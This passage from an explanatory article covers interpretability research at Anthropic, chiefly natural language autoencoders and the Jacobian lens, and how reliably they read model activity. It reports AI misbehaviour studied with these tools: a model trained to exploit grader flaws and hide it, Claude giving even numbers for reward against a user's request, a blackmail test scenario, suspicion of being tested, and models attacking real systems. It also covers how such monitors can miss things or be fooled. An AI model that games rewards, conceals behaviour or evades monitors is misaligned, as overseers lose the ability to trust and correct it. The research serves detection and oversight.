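where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on ordinary summaries of the text that the model had read, because some early attempts without this step had produced gibberish. The rebuilt activity then explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance. Further training raised this to between 60 and 80 percent.

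The method helped Anthropic investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had inferred from weak evidence that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

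In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on that. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for a number ending in 91 were active before the calculator ran and that they outweighed the features for the calculator's result.

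An NLA also helped in a test with a known answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its responses, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents tried to find the root cause of the model's behavior. Agents with an NLA found it even without access to the model's training data, but SAEs did not reliably help. The SAEs had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the grading flaws that connected them. The NLA result depended on the layer, since explanations from an NLA trained just before the middle of the network mentioned the grading flaws, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific habits.

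Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, produces single words instead of paragraphs. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to find which words correspond to the activity at a middle layer. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that Anthropic's researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and Claude changed its answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together. This is strong evidence that one representation is used in several later calculations.

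The average can be noisy because some positions are much less informative than others. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar patterns of activity, calculate a separate table for each group, and mostly discard the groups that give poor results. Their version more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

### Checking the translations

An NLA's text can be fluent but wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked its claims about what the model had read, which are easy to verify. The text contained false claims at a substantial rate, which did not fall with training. General claims were more reliable than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, the text identified the subject correctly but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The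 researchers therefore read the texts for themes, which amounts to choosing a coarser scale than that of the texts themselves.

They also tested whether the texts correspond to something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they edited the NLA's text to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activity. The rhyme changed about half the time. In another experiment, Claude gave even numbers when a user asked for odd ones, because under its instructions, even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text made odd answers more common. The second result is more convincing, because the edit did not mention the answer the model then gave.

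Some questions, such as whether a model suspects that it is being tested, have no known answer to check against. For this one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA's measure of suspicion changed in the expected direction. It was higher in tests than in real use, and making the tests more realistic tended to reduce it. In 7 of 16 tests, the NLA detected suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts even though the model never wrote about it. But in a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model expressed in writing. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens per response, but the NLA often detected no suspicion even at tokens right next to where the model had expressed it.

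A more basic criticism concerns the training objective. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can let the reconstructor identify the right activity without describing it correctly. If a verbalizer wrote "French kings" whenever the activity concerned Korean chronicles, and only then, the reconstructor could learn this convention and rebuild the activity perfectly.

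Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French. Neither change affected the reconstruction much, so a code in the exact wording is unlikely, but a consistent falsehood would survive translation. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

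*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence of the same problem from a similar system that Chalnev developed independently. That system's texts identified the right activity among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activity. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, and a paragraph can supply those in many ways without being accurate.

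Researchers are trying to make the checks more independent. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests individual claims and compares the original reconstructor with one that has not learned the verbalizer's conventions because the two did not train together. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first recover the source text from the activity, then have a separate model answer questions about it. Anyone can inspect the recovered text before trusting the answers. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning and up to 9.3 points more of the details than the best earlier method. However, a reconstruction of what a model read is easier to check than an explanation of what it did with the information, and a monitor may need the explanation.

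### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks, which had proven difficult. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction.

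Part of the reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, such as when they attacked real computer systems.

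Lindsey reports that translating activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on such tools. But the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. In experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a measure of suspicion flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing tests. That rate is acceptable for comparing one test with another, but a monitor with the same rate would flag 40,000 of every million conversations, and someone would have to search those for the few that matter.
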